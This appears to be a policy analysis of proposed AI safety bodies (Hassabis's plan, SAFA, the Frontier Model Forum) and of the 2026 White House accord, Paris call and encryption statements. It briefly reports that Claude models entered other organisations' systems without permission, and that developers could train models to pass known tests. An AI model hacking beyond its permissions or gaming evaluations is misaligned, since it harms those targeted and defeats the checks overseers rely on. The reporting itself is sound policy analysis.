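FINRA is a private non-profit, funded by brokerage firms, that writes rules for those firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. It can enforce its rules because US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, so an expelled firm loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

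Hassabis's version would begin as a voluntary scheme. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and a model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". Its developer would submit it for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safety limits. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with the national security tests. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", passing it could become a condition of deploying a frontier model in the US market. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

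At first the body would consult the labs it was testing when developing its tests. Hassabis wanted it to build its own tests later and keep them secret, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer. He expected the body to replace outdated tests perhaps every three months. He told Axios that the board would have an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), with further seats for industry, government and open-source developers. He hoped the body could be working before the end of the year.

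He didn't explain who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. A company could therefore support the voluntary stage and still oppose the mandatory one. Keeping a model off the market would probably also require an act of Congress, or at least a legal power that a private body doesn't have.

### Consultation and praise

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration and European officials and showing the plan to virtually every major AI lab, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. He had discussed it at length with Amodei, whom he considers a friend, and thought it was "very compatible" with Amodei's and Altman's ideas. He said the debate had needed something concrete.

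Having one author draft the plan and consult rivals privately has advantages over drafting by committee. The text can be more coherent, and rivals can object before anyone has taken a public position that would be embarrassing to give up. But most of the people Hassabis consulted ran large labs. Smaller developers who first heard of the plan when it was nearly finished had good reason to suspect that it would suit the companies that had already seen it.

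Altman called the published proposal "thoughtful", Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions", and Nadella also praised it. Axios reported that Anthropic's Jack Clark had called the framework "excellent", but thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes his post in full. Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier agreed on third-party testing and that it was "excellent to see" Hassabis laying out a framework for it. He was glad that somebody had produced a design, but that doesn't mean he accepted this one. Anthropic's chief executive still wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases.

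A reader can tell praise from endorsement by asking what the speaker would have to take back if their company never joined. Altman, Musk and Clark would have had nothing to take back, because in the remarks that journalists quoted, none of them offered money, promised to submit an unreleased model or agreed to abide by a failed test. In July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI all praised the proposal in similar terms. Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body with Google, but reports on the plan did not name Microsoft or xAI as partners.

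An AI executive, speaking anonymously, warned the Los Angeles Times that agreement within the industry wouldn't be enough because the plan also needed the government's support, which turned out to be harder to get.

### From an essay to a working group

An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began talking soon after the essay appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. They first wanted a body under federal oversight, as Hassabis had proposed, and the White House drafted an executive order. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the order stalled because it didn't win enough support inside the administration.

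In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same press reports for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the order. The two explanations are compatible, since officials who disliked the order could cite the opposition of two of the country's best-known chief executives. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. If that is right, the companies didn't drop government supervision to escape it. However, the account relies on anonymous sources and is flattering to the companies.

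OpenAI announced the change of direction in general terms on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company would work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". He presented these standards as an addition to mandatory federal rules, which he asked Congress to pass before it adjourned.

Three days later, Amodei published an essay that called for a slower pace and for coordination on testing and auditing. The essay drew a good deal of attention to the talks, but The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* found that they were already under way. Hassabis supported the essay on X and linked it to "our proposal for an industry-wide standards body" (the post is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026).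 In July he had published his own manifesto for a body that the United States would establish. The September text was only a social media post, but its shift from "my" to "our", and from a federal body to an "industry-wide" one, describes fairly well how the plan had changed.

On 15 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google. It traced the idea to Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported Lehane as saying the discussions had lasted several weeks, though they had begun in July. The confirmation is good evidence that the talks existed and that OpenAI was willing to acknowledge its part in them publicly, but it is weaker evidence about Google and Anthropic, because OpenAI can't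 commit either of them to anything. Even Hassabis no longer ran the Google teams that would have to hand over its models for testing.

### What SAFA would do

The plan acquired a working name on 24 September, when The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. According to 李's summary, its main jobs would be:

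- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

SAFA would also choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluating. Its most useful job may be defining what the existing commitments require. For example, companies promised "reasonable precautions" against election deepfakes, and a common definition of that phrase would have given outsiders a standard to check them against.

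The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. They wanted to supplement CAISI's testing but had not worked out who would run which tests. Membership was also undecided. The planners didn't expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or most developers of open models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Stan noted that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

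The group was considering well-known people for the top posts, including Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who had run the White House science office under President Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. For scientific adviser, it had discussed Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on the list. The names suggest that the planners wanted credibility with both parties and with safety researchers, though Christiano's board seat would be awkward in a body that has to be fair to OpenAI's competitors.

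As of 5 December 2026, SAFA is best described as a plan. The reports by The Information, Stan and 李 all describe something the companies hoped to create, although one news aggregator lists it as already launched. On 4 December, The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) covered Hassabis's support for a separate set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace. It still described him as having called for international standards, with no mention of his having founded a body to write them. A real launch would come with a named chief executive, a list of members and a charter, or at least some of these. Even a launch might not mean much at first. When the Frontier Model Forum opened in July 2023, its founders still had to write its charter and set up an advisory board (Fortune, 2023).

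### How the Frontier Model Forum makes and publishes a position

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which works on safety standards, so it isn't obvious why they would need another organisation to do so. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying best practices, advancing the science of AI safety, and sharing information. Representatives of the member companies sit on the operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole, and members' fees cover all the Forum's costs.

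The Frontier Model Forum's four founders admitted Amazon and Meta in May 2024, and a June 2025 copy of the Forum's *Membership* page listed all six companies. By August 2026, the Forum's home page named only the four founders. Amazon and Meta may have left, or the page may just show the founders. In either case, when a claim says "the Forum's members" support something, it helps to check who the members were on that date.

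The Forum often arrives at a common position by finding out what its members already do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations explains that staff interview safety experts from the member firms, bring them together in workshops and publish the result. This keeps the recommendations practical, but they rarely go far beyond what the members are comfortable with. For example, a 2026 Frontier Model Forum brief on incident reporting offers only "preliminary recommendations". The Forum's description of its governance doesn't mention how the board votes, but with four or six paying members, a strong objection from one could probably stop a text.

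Members sometimes also endorse a joint publication individually. The Forum published a framework for rating how serious it is when someone bypasses a model's safeguards to misuse it for hacking, and executives from Amazon, Anthropic and Google supplied separate statements of support. Separate statements make it easier to notice which members are missing. Anthropic said it was "pleased to support" the work, which does not commit it to using the ratings.

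The Frontier Model Forum says it doesn't lobby, though Confino expected in 2023 that it would. It does respond in writing when US agencies ask the public for comments, and lists replies on managing the misuse of models, on biological and chemical AI models, and on the government's AI Action Plan. US lobbying law generally doesn't count answers to a published request as lobbying, so the Forum can tell officials what its members think and still keep its word.

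The Forum has the most power over a company when it joins. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish its guidelines for assessing them, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research and commit money for at least three years. The Forum's published terms include no inspections or fines once a company has joined, and no power to hold back a model.

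| | Hassabis's proposal (July) | SAFA plan (September) | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | Federal | None | None |
| Money | Mostly from industry | Not reported | Members' fees |
| Tests models itself | Yes, with federal agencies | Undecided | Not one of its tasks |
| Who takes part | Volunteers, later every frontier developer in the US market | Undecided | Companies that apply and qualify |
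| Penalty for refusing | Loss of the US market, once reviews are mandatory | Not set out | None published |
| Slowdown | Could coordinate one | Not among the reported functions | Not one of its tasks |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum cooperate most readily when it protects their business. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses. A year later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to catch Chinese competitors that train cheaper models on the answers of American ones, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Every member gains from stopping this, so none has to be forced. A body that asked a member to delay a profitable model would need more than voluntary cooperation, which is presumably why the SAFA planners discussed testing and certification. They would also have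 to settle whether competition law allows rivals to cooperate that closely. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation without solving the problem.

### Would the largest firms write rules that shut out others?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had also been at the Evian lunch. On 13 September he wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the real dispute is over who writes them. The Straits Times reported that he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

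A standards body can burden small competitors even if nobody involved wants it to. Suppose, for illustration, that preparing a model for review costs $10 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. A 30-day wait is also easier for a company whose older models are still selling well.

The content of the rules can also favour the leading firms, because those firms are likely to write down what they already do. Hassabis wanted developers to fix critical weaknesses found after release. OpenAI can do so by changing the model on its own servers. A developer of open-weight models can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. A rule that sounds neutral could therefore be impossible for open-weight developers to follow. According to 李, some people in the industry feared this kind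 of barrier and thought open-model developers would struggle to get a say in the standards.

Hassabis's main answer is that models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Lehane likewise wanted federal safety rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. Either approach would exempt most start-ups for now. Whether they stay exempt depends on how the threshold moves, and different parts of Hassabis's proposal would have opposite effects on it.

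If the threshold rises along with the best models, a company two years behind will always be exempt. The Frontier Model Forum uses a moving definition for its membership, under which a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. But a model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous cyber capabilities and worse could be available in open models that no government controls. A threshold fixed at a certain level of danger will cover those models, but it will also cover the smaller companies that the exemption was supposed to protect. The people who set the threshold will have to choose between the two approaches, and under the SAFA plan they would work for a body founded by three of the largest developers.

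Another reply is that writing good tests takes people who understand frontier models, many of whom work at the frontier labs. ETV Bharat reported doubts among industry insiders that the federal testing centre had enough expertise or money. An outside expert told Fortune in 2023 that companies can't be responsible for limiting their own influence because that burden lies with policymakers. Expertise is a good reason to consult the labs, but it doesn't follow that they should found the body, pay for it and choose its chief executive. The independent board majority and secret tests that Hassabis proposed would have reduced the labs' control, but nobody has reported whether the plan for SAFA kept either.

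The critics also have interests. Cohere competes with all three companies, and Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, just as Google's don't make Hassabis's wrong. Gomez's question about who gets to participate would be fair even if Cohere stood to gain from the answer.

### Would it be strong enough to matter?

Other critics thought the companies were asking for too little. Brookings, which receives donations from Google and Meta, made this argument about the Evian remarks two weeks before Hassabis published his essay. It wanted governments to take up the offer of common standards, involve civil society in writing them, and make them enforceable, because a voluntary standard would be only a suggestion. It pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force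 can't fine countries, but those it blacklists have trouble doing business with the world's banks. Brookings also went beyond what the companies had offered by asking that the standards cover how AI companies treat competitors and customers, for instance whether app developers can get the computing power they need.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, was disappointed for a different reason. He wrote that Hassabis proposed to find out whether models are dangerous without a plan for what to do once they are. That is slightly unfair, because a mandatory test would keep a dangerous model off the US market and Hassabis did mention a coordinated slowdown, though only in half a sentence. A working slowdown would need a condition for starting it, somebody with the authority to order it, a way to verify that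 each lab had actually slowed down, and a penalty for any lab that hadn't. Aaron Scher, another critic whom thezvi quoted, doubted that the body could enact, verify or enforce a slowdown.

Eli Tyre found a more specific gap in Hassabis's proposal. Read literally, it calls for review only before a model's release, so a company could build a very capable model, never release it, and use it internally to develop an even better one without review. This is the automated AI research that worried the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier".

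Peter Wildeford thought FINRA was a poor model for AI because it made regulatory capture more likely. thezvi agreed that it couldn't replace full government action, and concluded that FINRA works with the SEC behind it and that an AI version would need its own SEC. This objection became much stronger in September. The July proposal at least had a route to federal supervision and compulsory reviews. Without a government, SAFA could expel a member, but the member could go on selling its models.

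Foreign developers would have even less reason to cooperate. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* pointed out that the only incentive Hassabis offered them was access to the US market, which a private body can't withhold. China had already called for a global AI organisation open to every country instead of one led by the United States.

Giving SAFA more power would answer Soares and Scher's criticism but strengthen Gomez's complaint, since a cartel that can keep products off the market is worse than one that can only publish advice. Government supervision would help with both problems, because it could make the rules binding and stop the founders from bending them. Connor Leahy, who wanted a ban on superintelligence, rejected the whole approach and thought industry should have no regulatory power.

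### The lack of a public alternative

The companies can reply to both groups of critics that no public regulator was available. Senators left Washington for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Senator Maria Cantwell's 7 October framework would have a federal agency write safety standards and would require independent audits before release. It overlaps with much of SAFA, but it was only a proposal. The companies did sign a separate accord with the White House, and they discussed its first deadlines with officials on 3 December.

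Some people prefer an independent body even when a government one is available. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argued for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes", so a regulator that answered to him might not have pressed the companies very hard. This is a decent argument for keeping some distance from a particular administration, but a much weaker one for a body that answers only to the companies it judges.

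The claim that there is no alternative is also true mainly of the US federal government. Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI, including a dedicated regulator, independent evaluation of models and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) cautioned that there was no draft law yet. By early September the California legislature had passed a bill, supported by OpenAI, to register AI auditors and keep them independent, a role similar to one planned for SAFA.

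An industry body could make public rules less likely by letting politicians claim that the problem is already being handled. Brookings had worried in July that purely technical standards would give governments this excuse. Lehane has promised that industry standards would complement the law, not replace it, which will be easy to check once SAFA exists. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic start citing SAFA as a reason for Congress to wait, the critics will have been right about its purpose.

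## Wording the text and what it binds the signatories to

While SAFA was still a plan, the companies behind it signed several shorter texts. Anthropic and OpenAI signed four between 29 September and 5 December 2026: an accord with President Trump, a declaration in Paris, a statement on encryption with six other technology companies, and a second statement on encryption by the two alone. Because the same two companies signed all four, the differences in wording probably reflect the subject and the other signatories more than how seriously Anthropic and OpenAI take safety.

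The table sets out, for each text, who has to do what, by when, who checks, and what follows if they don't.

| Text | What the companies undertook | By when | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies: four layers of controls and audits, and regular meetings on standards | No dates until 3 December | Each company's own team, auditor and board committee | No penalty |
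| Paris call, 9 November | Ten companies: disclose risks, let independent experts evaluate models, be able to interrupt them, strengthen internal oversight | No dates announced | Experts would check the models, but nobody has the job of checking the signatories | No penalty announced |
| Eight-company statement, 2 December | Continue helping others to change their encryption | "As soon as possible", for everyone | Nobody | No penalty |
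| Anthropic and OpenAI statement, 5 December | Change the encryption of their own systems, restrict access to their findings, add safeguards to their models | First half of 2027 for their systems, no date for the safeguards | Nobody | No penalty |

### The White House accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at a White House meeting on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Altman was giving the keynote at the company's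 developer conference that day, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. It describes four layers of control for any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
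2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Companies organise their financial reporting in much the same way. US law requires listed companies to have an outside auditor and an independent audit committee. The law also defines independence, and accounting standards specify what the auditor should look for. The accord, however, leaves open who will choose the AI auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit (2026) pointed out. Business Standard's *US AI accord* added that there is no common testing method. A company could hire a friendly firm, give it a narrow task and still claim to have the third layer.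 The fourth has a similar weakness at Meta, where Zuckerberg has long controlled a majority of the votes, so even directors with no other ties to him depend on him for their seats.

Critics focused on the verbs. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, objected to the key sentence. In it, the companies "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. Nobody can show that a company has breached a statement of what it believes it should do. Government lawyers would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement and write "will" or "shall". The critic found "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards and best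 practices. AI Central, a newsletter that accuses the leading labs of regulatory capture, also found "should" throughout the 308-word text.

These criticisms give too little weight to another sentence, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, in which the companies call the controls and audits critical, whether or not the law requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That is a promise by any ordinary reading. Zuckerberg took it as one, posting that the leaders of the American labs "have committed" to controls and audits, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But Republic World overstated the promise by describing the layers as mandatory. In September it had no deadline, so a company without an auditor could always say it was still looking for one.

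The accord's most demanding wording is about hacking. It commits companies to ensuring that their models don't hack, which is a result, and a single intrusion would show that a company hadn't achieved it. An audit is only a procedure, so a company can complete one and still release a dangerous model. Three of the six companies had recently disclosed hacking failures. Mascellino mentioned four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, as well as testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. All three companies would have fallen short of the accord if it had applied over the summer.

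Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. "Morally binding" is more accurate, because no court will enforce the text. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the accord as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. The signatories and their allies also disagreed about what it was for. Amodei told reporters that it was "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as finished, as Basu reported.

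Companies that had disagreed in public all summer could sign the accord because of what it leaves out. None of its four layers involves slowing down, which Amodei had been asking for. It opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is very close to what Zuckerberg had argued two weeks earlier when he rejected a coordinated approach. AI Central's complaint that the companies had agreed to less than any of them had publicly demanded is fair for Anthropic and OpenAI, but Meta had made no such demands.

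### How the December meeting added dates

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. According to a White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), they set four milestones.

| Step | Deadline | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies agreed |
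| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The companies agreed |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" |

The companies "committed" to having minimum standards but said only that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same deadline. A company without the standards on 1 February 2027 will therefore have broken its word, while one whose committee hasn't met will be able to say that it tried. Executives may have had an innocent reason for the weaker phrase, since they can't order independent directors to attend on a particular day, and some companies may first have to create the committee. Still, eight weeks is enough time to arrange a board meeting.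 The weaker phrase also applies to the step in which directors would find out whether management had done everything else.

The nouns matter as much as the verbs. By the end of December, a company has to announce a *process* for implementing controls, which could be a plan it has yet to carry out. The minimum standards are *internal*, so the six companies could each set different ones, and the reported milestones don't require them to publish any. Hiring an auditor is the easiest step for outsiders to check, if the companies name the firms.

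AI Central claimed in September that every frontier lab already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board-level oversight. If that is true, the December deadlines are very easy to meet. But the accord required something new if some companies did need another month to form a team and find an auditor.

The White House chose these verbs, so a company that misses a date could dispute them more easily than a page its chief executive had signed. The dates are still a large improvement on the September text, because from January an outsider can ask Google for the name of its auditor. In October, Google could have given almost any answer to an outsider who asked whether it was keeping to the accord.

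### The Paris call

The Paris call has more clauses than the accord and divides the work among more parties. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants, some by video, to continue a discussion begun over lunch in Evian. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes in detail what the signatories promised.

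Developers of advanced models promised to tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They would also let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, set up ways to interrupt them, and strengthen their internal oversight. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and planned confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. Together, the signatories would build a common framework for evaluating models, covering malicious use and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository, and warn each other earlier about serious incidents. They also agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, which doesn't commit them to creating one.

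The Paris call differs from the White House accord mainly in who sees the results. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The Paris call would make some of the evaluators' findings public, so readers could compare different companies' models. That would be an improvement, but someone would still have to decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and developers will have strong views about that.

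In the French presidency's account, as both ABC Color and Libnanews (2026) relayed it, developers would set up mechanisms for interrupting their models. This is easy to misread as a promise to use them. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the firms had committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong, but a company can set up a mechanism and never use it. The promise is weaker still for signatories with open-weight models, such as Mistral AI, because they can't interrupt copies that others have downloaded.

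Leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, as did the US Treasury secretary, but none of their countries is on the list of signatories that the Canadian prime minister's office released. That list, given in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, however, counted Japan among the first governments to endorse the call. Anyone who wants to hold Japan to the declaration would need to check the current list first, since it is still open to new names.

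The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-governmental organisations also signed, including LawZero, founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed this text. Some of the other signatories don't obviously compete at the frontier. Synthesia, for example, makes videos with artificial presenters, and could reasonably claim that a clause on advanced models has little to do with it. Cohere signed even though its chief executive had accused the dominant American labs of forming a cartel. He seems to have objected less to a text that governments and smaller firms also signed.

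Libnanews noted that the French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable and no sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. The whistleblower channels could partly make up for the lack of enforcement if governments build them, because an employee who knew that a company was hiding a risk would have somewhere safe to report it.

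### The two statements on encryption

Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and digital-signature methods designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break the older methods that protect most internet traffic. Organisations have been moving to it for years, partly because an adversary can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says this is already happening, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026).

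On 2 December the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to act quickly, and revealed that AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a statement of support the same day. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduced the two-sentence statement in full. In the first sentence, the companies "strongly support" government guidance that organisations adopt the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as soon as possible. In the second, they say they are working to help organisations and governments do so.

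Neither sentence contains a promise about the companies' own systems. Oracle could leave its encryption alone until 2035 without contradicting the text. The second sentence describes work already under way and doesn't specify how much help the companies would give, so they could hardly fail to live up to it. The statement was useful mainly as a signal to other organisations. An IT manager who doubted the NSA could now see that eight of the world's largest technology suppliers took its advice seriously.

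It also left people guessing. Cloudflare had just signed the text with seven others, but a social media post by its chief executive, Matthew Prince, was far more specific. He wrote that Cloudflare had received a briefing, that it was "a big deal", and that he couldn't give all the details yet. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quoted him as advising organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which secure web traffic, online banking and card payments, could be at risk.

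Anthropic had added to the confusion two days earlier by publishing papers about a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack would beat existing methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses, but a casual reader could easily have concluded that both the old and the new encryption were failing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity firms soared. It describes the statement that Anthropic and OpenAI issued on Saturday 5 December as part of a coordinated effort with the administration to avoid a repeat of the confusion.

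The statement runs to five paragraphs, which mix four kinds of content.

The first makes factual claims. Researchers at the two companies separately found the flaws while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers, and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Readers can't test the last claim without knowing what the flaws are. US agencies had given the same reassurance, but after talking to the companies, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

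The statement then supports the government's call to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. This adds little to what both firms had signed three days earlier.

Midway through the statement, Anthropic and OpenAI promise that they are "aggressively" bringing forward the migration of their own systems "from several years out to the first half of 2027", and that critical systems will finish earlier. No other clause in the three company texts of that autumn, as first published, sets a date for something the signatories themselves have to do. If either company still relies on the old encryption methods in July 2027, it will have missed its deadline. Outsiders will be able to check part of this, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which encryption method the server uses. But they can't see inside the company's internal networks, and the statement doesn't define which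 systems are critical.

The companies also say that they have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or the exact timeline of their discoveries. They didn't name the vulnerable systems either. This secrecy makes sense because a detailed description would help attackers before defenders had time to change anything. But the companies are just as secretive about their other undertakings. They say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards so that the models don't help to develop new attacks. They give no dates or measures for this work, so an outsider can't tell a large improvement from a small one.

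In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies didn't mention a request in their statement, but they defended the research at some length as a way to learn what a model can do before its release and to give defenders time. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Restricting access to findings is compatible with part of the reported request, but the defence of research reads like an argument against the rest. The statement announces no pause, but this doesn't prove that the companies refused one, because they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

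The White House shared the statement on social media together with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said that the companies had to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". Cryptographic research isn't among the four layers, so he was relying on the spirit of the accord more than its wording. Vague promises are hard to enforce, but they carry a risk for the companies that sign them, because the government can stretch them to cover subjects that nobody discussed at the time.

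### Precise wording or a long list of signatories

People who draft a joint text usually have to choose between making it precise and getting many companies to sign. A simple model shows why. Give every possible duty a score from 0 (no burden) to 100 (a very heavy one), and suppose that each company has a highest score it would accept, with every level equally likely. If all the companies have to agree, the text can be only as strict as the least willing of them allows. For *n* companies chosen at random, that limit averages 100 ÷ (*n* + 1):

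| Companies | Strictest text that all would sign, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33 |
| 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 1 |

The cases fit this pattern fairly well at the extremes. The two-company text sets a deadline for the signatories' own systems. The August letter on cyberattacks, which had more than 100 corporate signatories, offers "principles for a collective response" in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The eight-company statement is closer to the letter, since it contains no promise. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it with six other companies on Wednesday, then made a dated promise on their own on Saturday. This is about as close to a controlled experiment as the subject gets, though the two companies also had three more days to agree on a date, and public alarm had given them a reason to be clearer.

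The middle of the table fits the pattern less well, because ten companies accepted more duties in Paris than eight accepted on encryption. One explanation is that the signatories aren't a random sample. Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris call, and drafters have to drop the strictest limits only if they need reluctant companies to sign. Another is that the Paris duties are general, so a company could "strengthen internal oversight" by, for example, hiring one more person.

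Precision also depends on the subject. Anthropic and OpenAI could write a clear promise about encryption because NIST had already published standards that define what a migrated system looks like. Nobody has published an equivalent for "robust internal controls" on a frontier model, and the December statement's sentence about safeguards is vague even though only two companies signed it. Both companies also had selfish reasons to keep the encryption promise, since they had just learned how weak their old encryption was. That makes it weaker evidence of how they would word a promise to delay a profitable model.

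Whether drafters should prefer a precise text with few signatories or a vaguer one with many depends on who benefits when only one company keeps its promise. If OpenAI changes its encryption, its users are safer whatever Meta does, so a two-company text loses nothing by leaving Meta out. A promise to slow down faces a prisoner's dilemma. Two firms could agree on exact terms and then abandon them when a third firm pulled ahead, so a vaguer text signed by every major developer may be a better start.

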